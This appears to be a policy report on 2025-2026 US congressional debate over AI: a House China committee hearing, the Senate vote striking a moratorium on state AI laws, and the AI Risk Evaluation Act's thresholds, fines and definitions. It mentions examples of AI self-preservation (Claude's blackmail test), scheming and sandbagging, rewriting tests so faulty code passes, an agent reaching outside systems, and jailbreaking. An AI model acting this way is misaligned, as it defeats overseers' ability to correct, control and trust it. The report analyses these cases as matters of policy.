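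Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, spent most of her five minutes on proposed budget cuts at NIST and on who should pay for the infrastructure that AI companies need. Then she called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Beall had used the word "existential" in his written statement but not in his speech, so she or her staff had probably read the statement before the hearing. Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, with consequences for everyone even if the United States kept control of its own. She also asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with.

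This question fitted the hearing's title least well, because an American victory in the race would not resolve it. Tokuda had no time left and requested written replies, but the space for them is blank in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### Safety, speed and mandatory testing

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He himself mainly feared that America would lose. Safety and speed seemed to him to conflict, so he asked Clark how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances. Clark disagreed that the two conflict, saying that people buy cars because they have seat belts and airbags, and that safer AI would likewise help American companies grow their market. Johnson wanted to believe him but put the same question to Mahnken, who answered that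 too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* treated this disagreement as the main story of the day.

Clark's comparison to car safety works for faults that a customer would notice. A business will pay more for a model that does not invent facts or leak data. Work on preventing loss of control mostly protects people who never bought the product, so buyers have less reason to pay for it. Federal law also requires seat belts and airbags, so cars are an odd example of safety that the market supplies by itself.

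Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether certain high-risk uses of AI should require at least minimal third-party checks, even if only to verify that a company met its own standards. Clark said the question showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", although he had told Johnson that he did not see that tradeoff. He thought it was too early for a mandate. Voluntary testing at the time covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and some kinds of cyberattack, and he wanted government and industry to agree on good tests before anyone decided whether to require them. When Khanna asked when that should happen, Clark said ideally within a year.

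It is sensible to design a test before making companies pass it, but the minimum that Khanna described did not depend on new tests, because a third party could have checked companies against their existing policies. Clark's timetable also left little time for legislation. If experts had finished the tests in June 2026, Congress would have had roughly six months to write and pass a law before the systems he forecast arrived. Congress moves slowly, so if it had waited because 2025 was "too early", it could easily have missed that deadline.

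Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought domestic rules would not be enough. He proposed an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to restrain what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". He seems to have been thinking mainly of autonomous weapons, and he was much less concerned about American behavior. Mahnken replied that the world was very far from any such agreement because the course of AI was so uncertain, and that the United States should start by leading its allies.

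Beall was more willing to say what the talks should cover. He wanted Washington to settle its aims on three subjects: AI that upsets the military balance, for instance by inventing new missiles or missile defenses; weapons that kill autonomously; and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what a rule on superintelligence would contain. Verification would be the hard part here too. If Anthropic needs a month to search a model it already has for hidden behavior, inspectors would struggle to vouch for a rival's model that they could barely examine. Limits on chips or data centers might be easier to check, but nobody at the hearing proposed such an agreement.

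### How the members divided

Sixteen members attended, eight from each party. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, and Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, did not speak. Four of the 14 who spoke, two from each party, raised loss of control.

| Member | Raised loss of control | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Yes | Rogue AI, DeepSeek, chip exports |
| Dunn (R) | Yes | Blackmail test, hidden behavior in Chinese models |
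| Moran (R) | Yes | AI that does its own research, electricity |
| Tokuda (D) | Yes | Agency budgets, infrastructure costs, superintelligence |
| Moulton (D) | No | International limits on AI, state laws |
| Johnson (R) | No | Safety against speed, data centers abroad |
| Khanna (D) | No | Mandatory verification, jobs |
| Torres (D) | No | Race to superintelligence, energy, chips |
| Brown (D) | No | Jobs and training |
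| LaHood (R) | No | State AI laws |
| Carson (D) | No | Propaganda and deepfakes |
| Moolenaar (R) | No | Chip smuggling, skilled immigration |
| Hinson (R) | No | Chinese copying, work with allies |
| Nunn (R) | No | Chinese military AI, cyberattacks |

Moulton, Johnson and Khanna asked about safety or limits on AI. Moolenaar, Ashley Hinson and Zach Nunn spoke only of competition with China, and Darin LaHood asked whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws, then before the Senate, would hold America back in that competition. The members' common ground was protecting American technology from China, as it was for the House members who wanted the National Security Agency to write an AI security playbook.

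Mentioning superintelligence is not a reliable sign of concern about it. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for the rest of the world. Torres was describing Beall's second race, but he left out the danger.

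Five members brought up jobs or energy: Shontel Brown and Khanna on jobs, Torres and Moran on energy, and Tokuda on both. On jobs, Clark advised starting by collecting data from AI companies. Beall worried that people would become "unemployable", and that the industry's talk of a universal basic income would end in the gulag.

### Other hearings in 2025

Seven weeks earlier, on May 8, the Senate Commerce Committee had held a larger AI hearing to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). All four witnesses were executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers for AI. Lima-Strong reported in *Transcript* (2025) that they urged senators to take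 a hands-off approach. Altman, who had embraced calls for regulation at a Senate hearing two years before, now said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous".

In their opening statements, Cruz and Moolenaar both wanted America to beat China, although Cruz spent much more of his time attacking regulation. The senior Democrats differed more. Maria Cantwell of Washington talked about electricity, chips, export controls and technical standards, but did not mention AI escaping human control. Krishnamoorthi showed a film clip on that subject and promised legislation to address it.

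The executives did not raise it in their opening remarks either. In his written statement, included in the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, Intrator warned about regulations that differ from state to state. Smith came nearest to the subject when he said the industry should build machines that help people become better, instead of machines that are better than people. On May 21 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held its own AI hearing. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Republicans there criticized Europe's AI law and stressed staying ahead of China.

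The choice of witnesses probably explains much of the contrast. The House China committee had invited Beall, an advocate who came to warn about superintelligence, and Clark, an executive whose company publicizes its own models' misbehavior. Tokuda drew on Beall's testimony and Dunn on Clark's newsletter, though Krishnamoorthi had chosen his clip before anyone testified. The same members might have held a very different hearing with four executives asking for fewer rules.

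The House Oversight subcommittee hearing of September 17 is less informative. The index in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists one document submitted by a member, Missouri Republican Eric Burlison. It is an article about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms. AlphaEvolve is an early example of the kind of AI that Moran had asked about, so at least one more Republican was interested in the subject. The choice of article does not show whether Burlison found the subject alarming.

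The case for a turning point therefore rests on a few people. The best evidence for it is that Moran followed his question with a bill, although the missing AGI Safety Act is strong evidence against it, the strongest there is. Even *Transformer* acknowledged that the optimism might be wishful thinking, since Congress then seemed ready to block state AI laws for a decade. Members also drew different lessons from the hearing. Carson, recalling it at another committee session in 2026 (*Transcript*), concluded that the stakes of the competition with China "could not be higher".

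## The Senate's 99-1 vote against a freeze on state AI laws

On June 25, 2025, the day of the China committee's hearing, three Republican senators asked their majority leader to drop a plan to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Six days later, the Senate voted 99-1 to cut the plan from the year's main budget bill. The fight was much closer than that vote. Hardly any of the members who explained their opposition mentioned AI escaping human control.

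### A ten-year ban in the House budget bill

The proposed freeze started in the House as a short passage in the budget reconciliation bill that carried most of President Trump's tax and spending program. It would have barred states, counties and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that House members had added an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

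When Congress overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. The moratorium included no such rule. Supporters said it would end a confusing patchwork of state laws and give Congress room to write its own (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), but the moratorium would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress did so.

Most of what the ban covered had little to do with advanced AI. The Markup (2025), a technology news site, cited a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations that about 43 states had enacted since 2016. In California alone, the ban put 20 existing laws and 30 proposals at risk. Its definition of an automated decision system included ordinary statistical modeling, so it might have applied to state rules on the formulas that insurers use. The ban would also have applied to rules for frontier developers. Under the House text, California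 probably could not have enforced its frontier AI law, SB 53, until 2035.

The House vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on June 3 that she had not known about the AI passage on pages 278 and 279 and would have voted no if she had. Only two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, voted against the bill, according to NewsNation's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she’ll oppose Trump’s budget bill over AI*. Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran, the Republicans who asked about loss of control at the China committee's hearing a month later, did not vote against it.

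### Broadband money and the budget rules

The Senate's Byrd rule limits a reconciliation bill to provisions with a direct effect on the federal budget. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises the Senate on its rules, judges which provisions qualify. A flat ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. The House bill combined such a ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its technology, according to the law firm DLA Piper, but the ban did not depend on that money. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of a grant, as The Texas Tribune (2025) explained.

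Cruz's June 5 version put $500 million for AI infrastructure into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to extend internet service. Roll Call (2025) reported that a state would qualify for the money only if it paused its AI regulations.

The Commerce Department had already committed BEAD's existing $42.45 billion to the states. The new text would have let the department take grants back from states that broke the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described the program as "optional."

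Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that the condition could also apply to the older money. The department had committed the $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, a state could not commit its share until it certified that it would not enforce its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new money. The department could also cancel a state's grant and reissue it with the condition attached.

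Cantwell's example was Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. To keep enforcing that law, Utah would have had to risk $317 million in broadband funding. Cantwell had an obvious interest in alarming Republican states, but a legal analysis by Arnold and Bullock (2025), *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, also thought the plain text would probably apply to existing broadband funding.

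Whether the moratorium was optional in practice depended on which money its conditions covered. Few states could have given up their whole broadband grant, but an even split of the new $500 million would have come to about $10 million a state. The parliamentarian approved the text on the weekend of June 21, then reopened her review. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that she would let the provision stay if its conditions applied only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Transformer had expected this, and thought California and New York might then decide that regulating AI was worth losing the money.

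| Version | Length | What a state risked by enforcing its AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | No choice: the ban applied to every state |
| Senate text, June 5 | 10 years | A share of the new $500 million and, on the critics' reading, of the existing $42.45 billion |
| Parliamentarian's terms, June 27 | 10 years | A share of the new $500 million |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 29 | 5 years | A share of the new $500 million, and possibly older grants if the state had accepted new money |

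The last entry is uncertain because the compromise did not specify which "grant funds awarded" the department could have taken back from a state that accepted the new money and then broke the terms.

### The deal that lasted a day

Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to Majority Leader John Thune on June 25, according to PYMNTS (2025). Blackburn and Hawley also cosponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill. Two days later 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the budget bill but said this part "threatens to undo all the work states have done" to protect people from the misuse of AI.

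If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. *The Texas Tribune* counted Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among its most ardent opponents. *Transformer* reported that Rick Scott of Florida and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota were also dissatisfied, and that two more Republicans were unsure. Cruz needed some of these votes to keep the provision, and he sought Blackburn's.

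Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz reached a deal on June 29 that cut the moratorium to five years and listed exemptions for laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered in Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, where the country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, a law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

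The exemptions were weaker than they sounded. The amendment, which the Congressional Record prints in full, protected "generally applicable" laws on these subjects, and only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law written specifically for AI is hard to call generally applicable, and companies could have gone to court over whether a burden was undue. LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted a lot of litigation and thought the text probably wouldn't protect the laws its drafters had in mind. Cantwell called the amendment "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

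Blackburn pulled out on Monday. Axios (2025) reported that she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the whole section.

The Senate took up the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill. Cruz told senators that the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) notes that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

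Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway.

The *Congressional Record* lists the amendment, No. 2814, as Blackburn's, "for herself and Ms. Cantwell". Inside Privacy also credits Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Markey had worked with Cantwell on an earlier amendment with the same aim, which may partly explain the difference. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote and did not speak in the short debate. His opposition to Trump's wider budget bill does not explain why he would want to keep this part of it.

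### How a close fight became 99 to 1

By the time senators voted, the moratorium's author had given up on it. A Republican who liked it could no longer save it, and a vote to keep it would have looked like siding with technology companies against children and the senator's own governor. The safe choice was to vote to remove it, whatever a senator thought of state AI laws. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

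The Senate never voted on the compromise, so there is no record of how many senators would have supported it. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, opponents of the moratorium would have had only three of the four firm Republican votes they needed. They might have won over Collins, Scott or Cramer, but the shorter moratorium and the new exemptions might also have persuaded some of the doubters to support the deal. Cruz had good reason to exaggerate when he said the deal would have passed easily, but it had a serious chance. Trump's technology advisers wanted a pause on state AI laws, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

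Democratic amendments on Medicaid payments and clean-energy tax credits failed that night by 48 to 52 or 47 to 53, with at most a couple of Republicans voting for them. A vote on the five-year version of the freeze could have been about as close.

Even if the Senate had kept the moratorium, it might not have passed the House. The changed budget bill had to return there, where Republicans could lose only three votes and Greene had promised to vote no if the moratorium was still in the bill. Speaker Mike Johnson considered the moratorium vital to national security and suggested on June 4 that it would stay, according to Caldwell (2025), *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

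### Children, singers and states' rights

Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke on the amendment before the vote, and neither mentioned superintelligence, loss of control or any other catastrophe. Blackburn said Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology". She said it had failed to pass bills on online privacy and digital copies of performers, while states had acted to protect children and entertainers. In her statement abandoning the deal, she also listed conservatives among the people she thought technology companies were exploiting.

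Cantwell's main concern was consumer protection. After the vote she said states could now keep fighting robocalls and deepfakes and writing safety laws for self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She had also spent much of June warning about the broadband money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had good AI laws and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. John Cornyn of Texas, for instance, was unsure what would happen to an AI law his state's governor had just signed. But he was also reluctant to impose any federal regulation on AI, because he doubted Congress could keep up with the technology.

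Greene came closest to an argument about advanced AI. Her main complaint was that the moratorium violated states' rights, but she also thought it "potentially dangerous" to tie states' hands for a decade. Writing of AI, she said that "even the experts warn they have no idea what it may be capable of", Fox News reported. After the Senate vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." She did not mention superintelligence or describe how people might lose control of AI, and no member of either chamber appears to have given superintelligence or loss of control as a reason for opposing the moratorium.

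Advocates outside Congress did try to link the moratorium to the risks of advanced AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, planned advertisements to remind conservatives of past warnings about superhuman AI "going rogue", including Cruz's. Mark Beall had warned the China committee about superintelligence that week, but when he criticized the moratorium to *The Texas Tribune*, he said it would put innovation above everything else and compared it to free trade agreements that had hurt Americans. Parents brought more immediate concerns to Congress. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products with no accountability.

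The compromise is the best evidence of how little catastrophic risk mattered. Blackburn was briefly willing to give up most state AI laws for five years, provided that laws protecting children and artists survived. The deal did not exempt laws requiring developers to test frontier models or report dangerous incidents, and Blackburn did not object to that omission when she abandoned the deal. A state could still have passed and enforced such a law by refusing the new money, but that option came from the budget rules, not from any negotiation over frontier safety.

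The vote mostly shows that senators would not defend a ban on state laws, with no federal rules to replace them, once Republican governors and parents opposed it. It does not show that 99 senators support regulating advanced AI. The number who have sponsored the whistleblower bill, seven, is a better guide to how many would sponsor a proposal about dangerous AI. The vote still had a large effect on AI safety because it left states free to regulate frontier developers, as California did less than three months later.

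### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, looking for a way to put preemption into the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA is not subject to the Byrd rule, so its drafters could have written a straightforward ban without attaching it to a grant. But the NDAA normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which a reconciliation bill does not.

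Hawley and Greene objected again. In a November 26 letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), opponents urged the leaders of both chambers to reject both a moratorium in the NDAA and a related executive order that the White House was considering. State officials argued that Congress had gone years without passing comprehensive laws on privacy or social media, so states could not count on it to regulate AI in their place.

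Congress left preemption out of the NDAA. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* named Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson among the Republicans who wanted states to keep making their own rules. All three had fought the moratorium in June, so their opposition continued after the bargain over broadband and country music. There was no roll call on the question this time, so the number of other senators who agreed with them is unknown.

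Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some BEAD broadband grant money from the states that had them. This was the second time in a year that broadband grants were used to put pressure on states.

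Trump's order could not freeze state AI laws as the moratorium would have. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so SB 53 and other state AI laws would stay in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. Trump acknowledged this limit in the order by directing White House advisers to recommend legislation for a national standard. That proposal was to leave state child-safety laws in place, one of the protections Blackburn had sought in June.

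In 2026 lawmakers of both parties began to offer preemption in exchange for federal safety requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override state laws on AI development for three years while regulating the largest developers. By September Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

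## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, three months after the Senate struck the moratorium, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal rule for advanced AI that would leave state laws in place. Their bill, S. 2938, would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and forbid those that refused to release their models.

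The bill would require officials to study whether AI systems could copy themselves, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and to draw up options that include nationalization. Neither sponsor mentioned any of this in his statement for *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley talked about national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal about infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. They may have judged that more voters worry about their jobs than about superintelligence.

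### Which models the bill would cover

S. 2938 would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Romney bill used the same threshold but added conditions about what the model could do and who could use it. S. 2938 has no such conditions, so it would cover a model that only forecast the weather if its training exceeded the threshold.

AI developers estimate the training compute of a language model by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens, and then by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so only these "active"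 parameters count. A model with 1 trillion active parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is 20% over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^25 operations and escape the bill.

This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. That stage should count too, because the bill counts all the computing power used in training. The bill's treatment of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is less clear. The law firm Cravath (2026) notes that distillation can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual operations. If only the new model's own training counts, a company could pass much of a covered model's ability to one that the bill doesn't cover.

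The threshold already looked too high by December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that the operation count includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably fewer operations.

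In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, the bill would have covered them but not most of the company's other 2026 models. Nesov roughly guessed that some of the smaller Opus models had 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens per parameter. That implies about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter below the threshold.

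Outsiders have trouble checking such numbers. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that the leading frontier models used roughly 10^27 operations in training, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is more than ten times Kaplan's figure for most Claude models. Both figures could be right if the largest models are much bigger than the rest. S. 2938 does not expressly require a company to tell the government when it starts a large training run, so the Energy Department might struggle to learn which models were covered.

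In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the bill's. It would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks objected that a 10^25 cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. A revenue or spending test like Anthropic's would address much of that objection, but S. 2938 has none, so Congress would need to add one if it lowered the bill's threshold.

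### Why changing the threshold would take an act of Congress

Nesov's estimates suggest how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. By his account, methods new in 2026 need about a third as much computation as earlier ones to get the same result. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as he supposed, a developer using the new methods could match it with about 10^26, which is the bill's threshold. After another improvement of the same size, a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would need only about 3 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would not cover it.

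A threshold can also catch models that turn out to be harmless. LawAI discussed both errors in comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California. It predicted that legislators would not include a way to update their rules unless someone championed one.

Hawley and Blumenthal included a way to update the definition, but it would be hard to use. The Secretary of Energy could write a rule with a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. S. 2938 creates no fast-track procedure for that resolution, so it would face the same hurdles as a bill, including the filibuster.

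Federal agencies normally write rules under powers that Congress has already given them, and those rules take effect unless Congress or a court intervenes. Under S. 2938, the Secretary's rule would take effect only if Congress acted, which makes it little more than a recommendation. This would keep the Energy Department from expanding its own jurisdiction, which Republicans wary of regulators might like. But members who had struggled to pass the bill would have to assemble nearly the same majority again each time advances in the technology made it outdated.

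### Taking part is enough

The bill would require each covered developer to participate in the program and, on request, give the Secretary the material the program needs. This material may include the model's code, training data and weights, along with detailed information about its design and training. The bill would also forbid anyone to deploy a covered model "unless that person is in compliance" with these requirements.

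S. 2938 would let a developer release a model whatever the test results, as long as the developer had participated and answered every request. If the department found that a model gives expert help with nerve agents and resists being shut down, it would have to send the developer a formal report identifying the risks, but the developer could still release the model the next day. Nobody would have the power to prohibit the release, which the Romney bill would have given to an official.

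The bill does not require the department to finish, or even start, testing a system before its release, a point that summaries tend to blur. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement by MacKenzie, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill requires developers to submit systems for testing before deployment, and Biometric Update described it similarly. The sponsors probably intended this. The text also leaves "participate" undefined and, oddly, has the program "offer" testing that is mandatory.

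Much would therefore depend on the Secretary, who could decide that a developer has not participated until testing is complete, turning the ban into a waiting period with no time limit, or could request nothing and let every release go ahead. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on chemical plant security, raised a related concern in its *Review* (2025). It acknowledged that the bill does not let the department regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty is a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one.

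As in the Romney bill, "deploy" covers only access outside the company, including open-source release, so the ban would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The duties to participate and hand over material are broader, covering anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered model for use in commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to begin training. The department could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model and test it, but could not stop the company from using it internally. A company might argue that these duties do not cover a model it built purely for its own research, because the model was not meant for use in commerce.

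The gap matters for loss of control because a dangerous model may cause harm before anyone sells it. At the June hearing, Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that carry out AI research, work a company would do internally. In 2026, an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems during a test.

The ban has no effective date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Secretary would have 90 days to set up the program, and developers could not take part until it existed. The bill also does not exempt models already on sale, so a literal reading would put their developers in violation on the first day. A committee could easily fix this at markup.

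### A fine of at least $1 million a day

Under S. 2938, a company that violated either the duties or the ban would owe at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The Romney bill had capped a company's penalty at $1 million a day.

Over a year, the minimum fine comes to $365 million. That would be 73% of AI revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue cutoff in Anthropic's proposal, 7.3% for a company earning $5 billion a year, and 0.73% for one earning $50 billion. A large company with a model bringing in $10 million a day could pay the minimum fine and keep $9 million a day before other costs. It would risk a higher fine, but the bill contains no guidance on when to impose one.

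The same minimum fine could ruin a small developer over late paperwork. A university laboratory that trained or substantially modified a covered model could owe $10 million for handing over a document ten days late. The bill sets no deadline for answering a request, so it is unclear when a document would count as late. It also does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, and it creates no appeal procedure.

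### What the program would test for

The bill would require the Secretary to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of its becoming law. The program would offer classified testing, as Mark Beall had urged in June. Testers would include red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would use methods at least as strong as real-world "jailbreaking", in which users find wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent assessments.

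The tests would measure how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary turns the model into a weapon. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Testers can find out whether a model will write an attack on a power grid by asking it to, but they can't test for damage to the labor market this way, because that depends on how thousands of employers use the model.

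The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven parts, and any one of them is enough. Most of them also describe ordinary software faults.

| What the AI system does | An ordinary fault that could qualify |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot with orders to write one paragraph writes three |
| Departs from rules its designers or operators set | A customer service bot offers a refund its operator had ruled out |
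| Changes operating rules or safety limits without permission | A coding assistant edits a settings file to finish a job |
| Goes beyond its intended scope | A tax assistant answers a medical question |
| Pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend | A coding assistant rewrites a test so that faulty code passes |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | No obvious harmless case |
| Is otherwise unpredictable in a way that is harmful to humanity | No obvious harmless case |

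An incident can meet the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" while people are still able to correct or stop the system. A model that ignored an operator's instruction once in every 10,000 responses would produce about 100 such scenarios in a million responses, even if the operator could correct each one in seconds.

The definition's breadth would do more harm in a law that punished developers for such incidents. S. 2938 would not fine a developer because its model had an incident, or even require the developer to report it. The definition mainly determines what officials count, and they could end up with a useless total that lumps a long-winded model together with one that disables its own monitoring. Sorting incidents by severity would solve this, and the bill allows the department to do so.

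"Scheming behavior", a narrower term, means behavior by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Testers have a particular reason to look for it, because a model that deliberately does badly on a test invalidates the result. But scheming is hard to establish, because a model that fails a chemistry test may be hiding its ability or may lack it, and its answers could look the same in both cases.

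The blackmail experiment that Jack Clark described in June shows how the two terms differ. Claude's threat to reveal an affair would count as a loss-of-control scenario, since nobody at the fictional company intended Claude to protect itself that way. The threat is a doubtful case of scheming because Claude made it openly.

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and may be able to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have all three characteristics.

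An AI system that only matches people could qualify if it met the other two conditions, so the bar is lower than in the usual definition and the term covers some of what others would call AGI. The lower bar makes sense for a warning system, since officials would want to start planning before AI became far more capable than people. The definition affects the studies and policy options that the bill requires, but no ban or fine depends on it.

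### Nationalization and the plan for permanent oversight

One of the program's tasks would be to develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Energy Department could propose nationalizing a company, but Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

The nationalization provision is striking in a bipartisan bill. Nationalization could mean anything from public ownership of a company to government control of a particular project, and the bill does not specify which. It also does not specify who decides that superintelligence "seems likely to arise", or on what evidence. The provision is best read as a request for a contingency plan, though it might still worry a company's investors.

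A broader plan would be due 360 days after the bill became law. If the program took its full 90 days to start, officials would have 270 days to test models and write recommendations. They would have to summarize their findings on weapons, self-replication, scheming and AI that develops other AI, and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The sponsors' 2023 framework also included licensing, but under this bill testing would come first.

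The plan would also have to include proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could reveal a large training run that a company had not disclosed. It would work less well if dangerous models needed little computation, which is why backslashN saw Anthropic's figures as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov was less worried because he estimated that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations.

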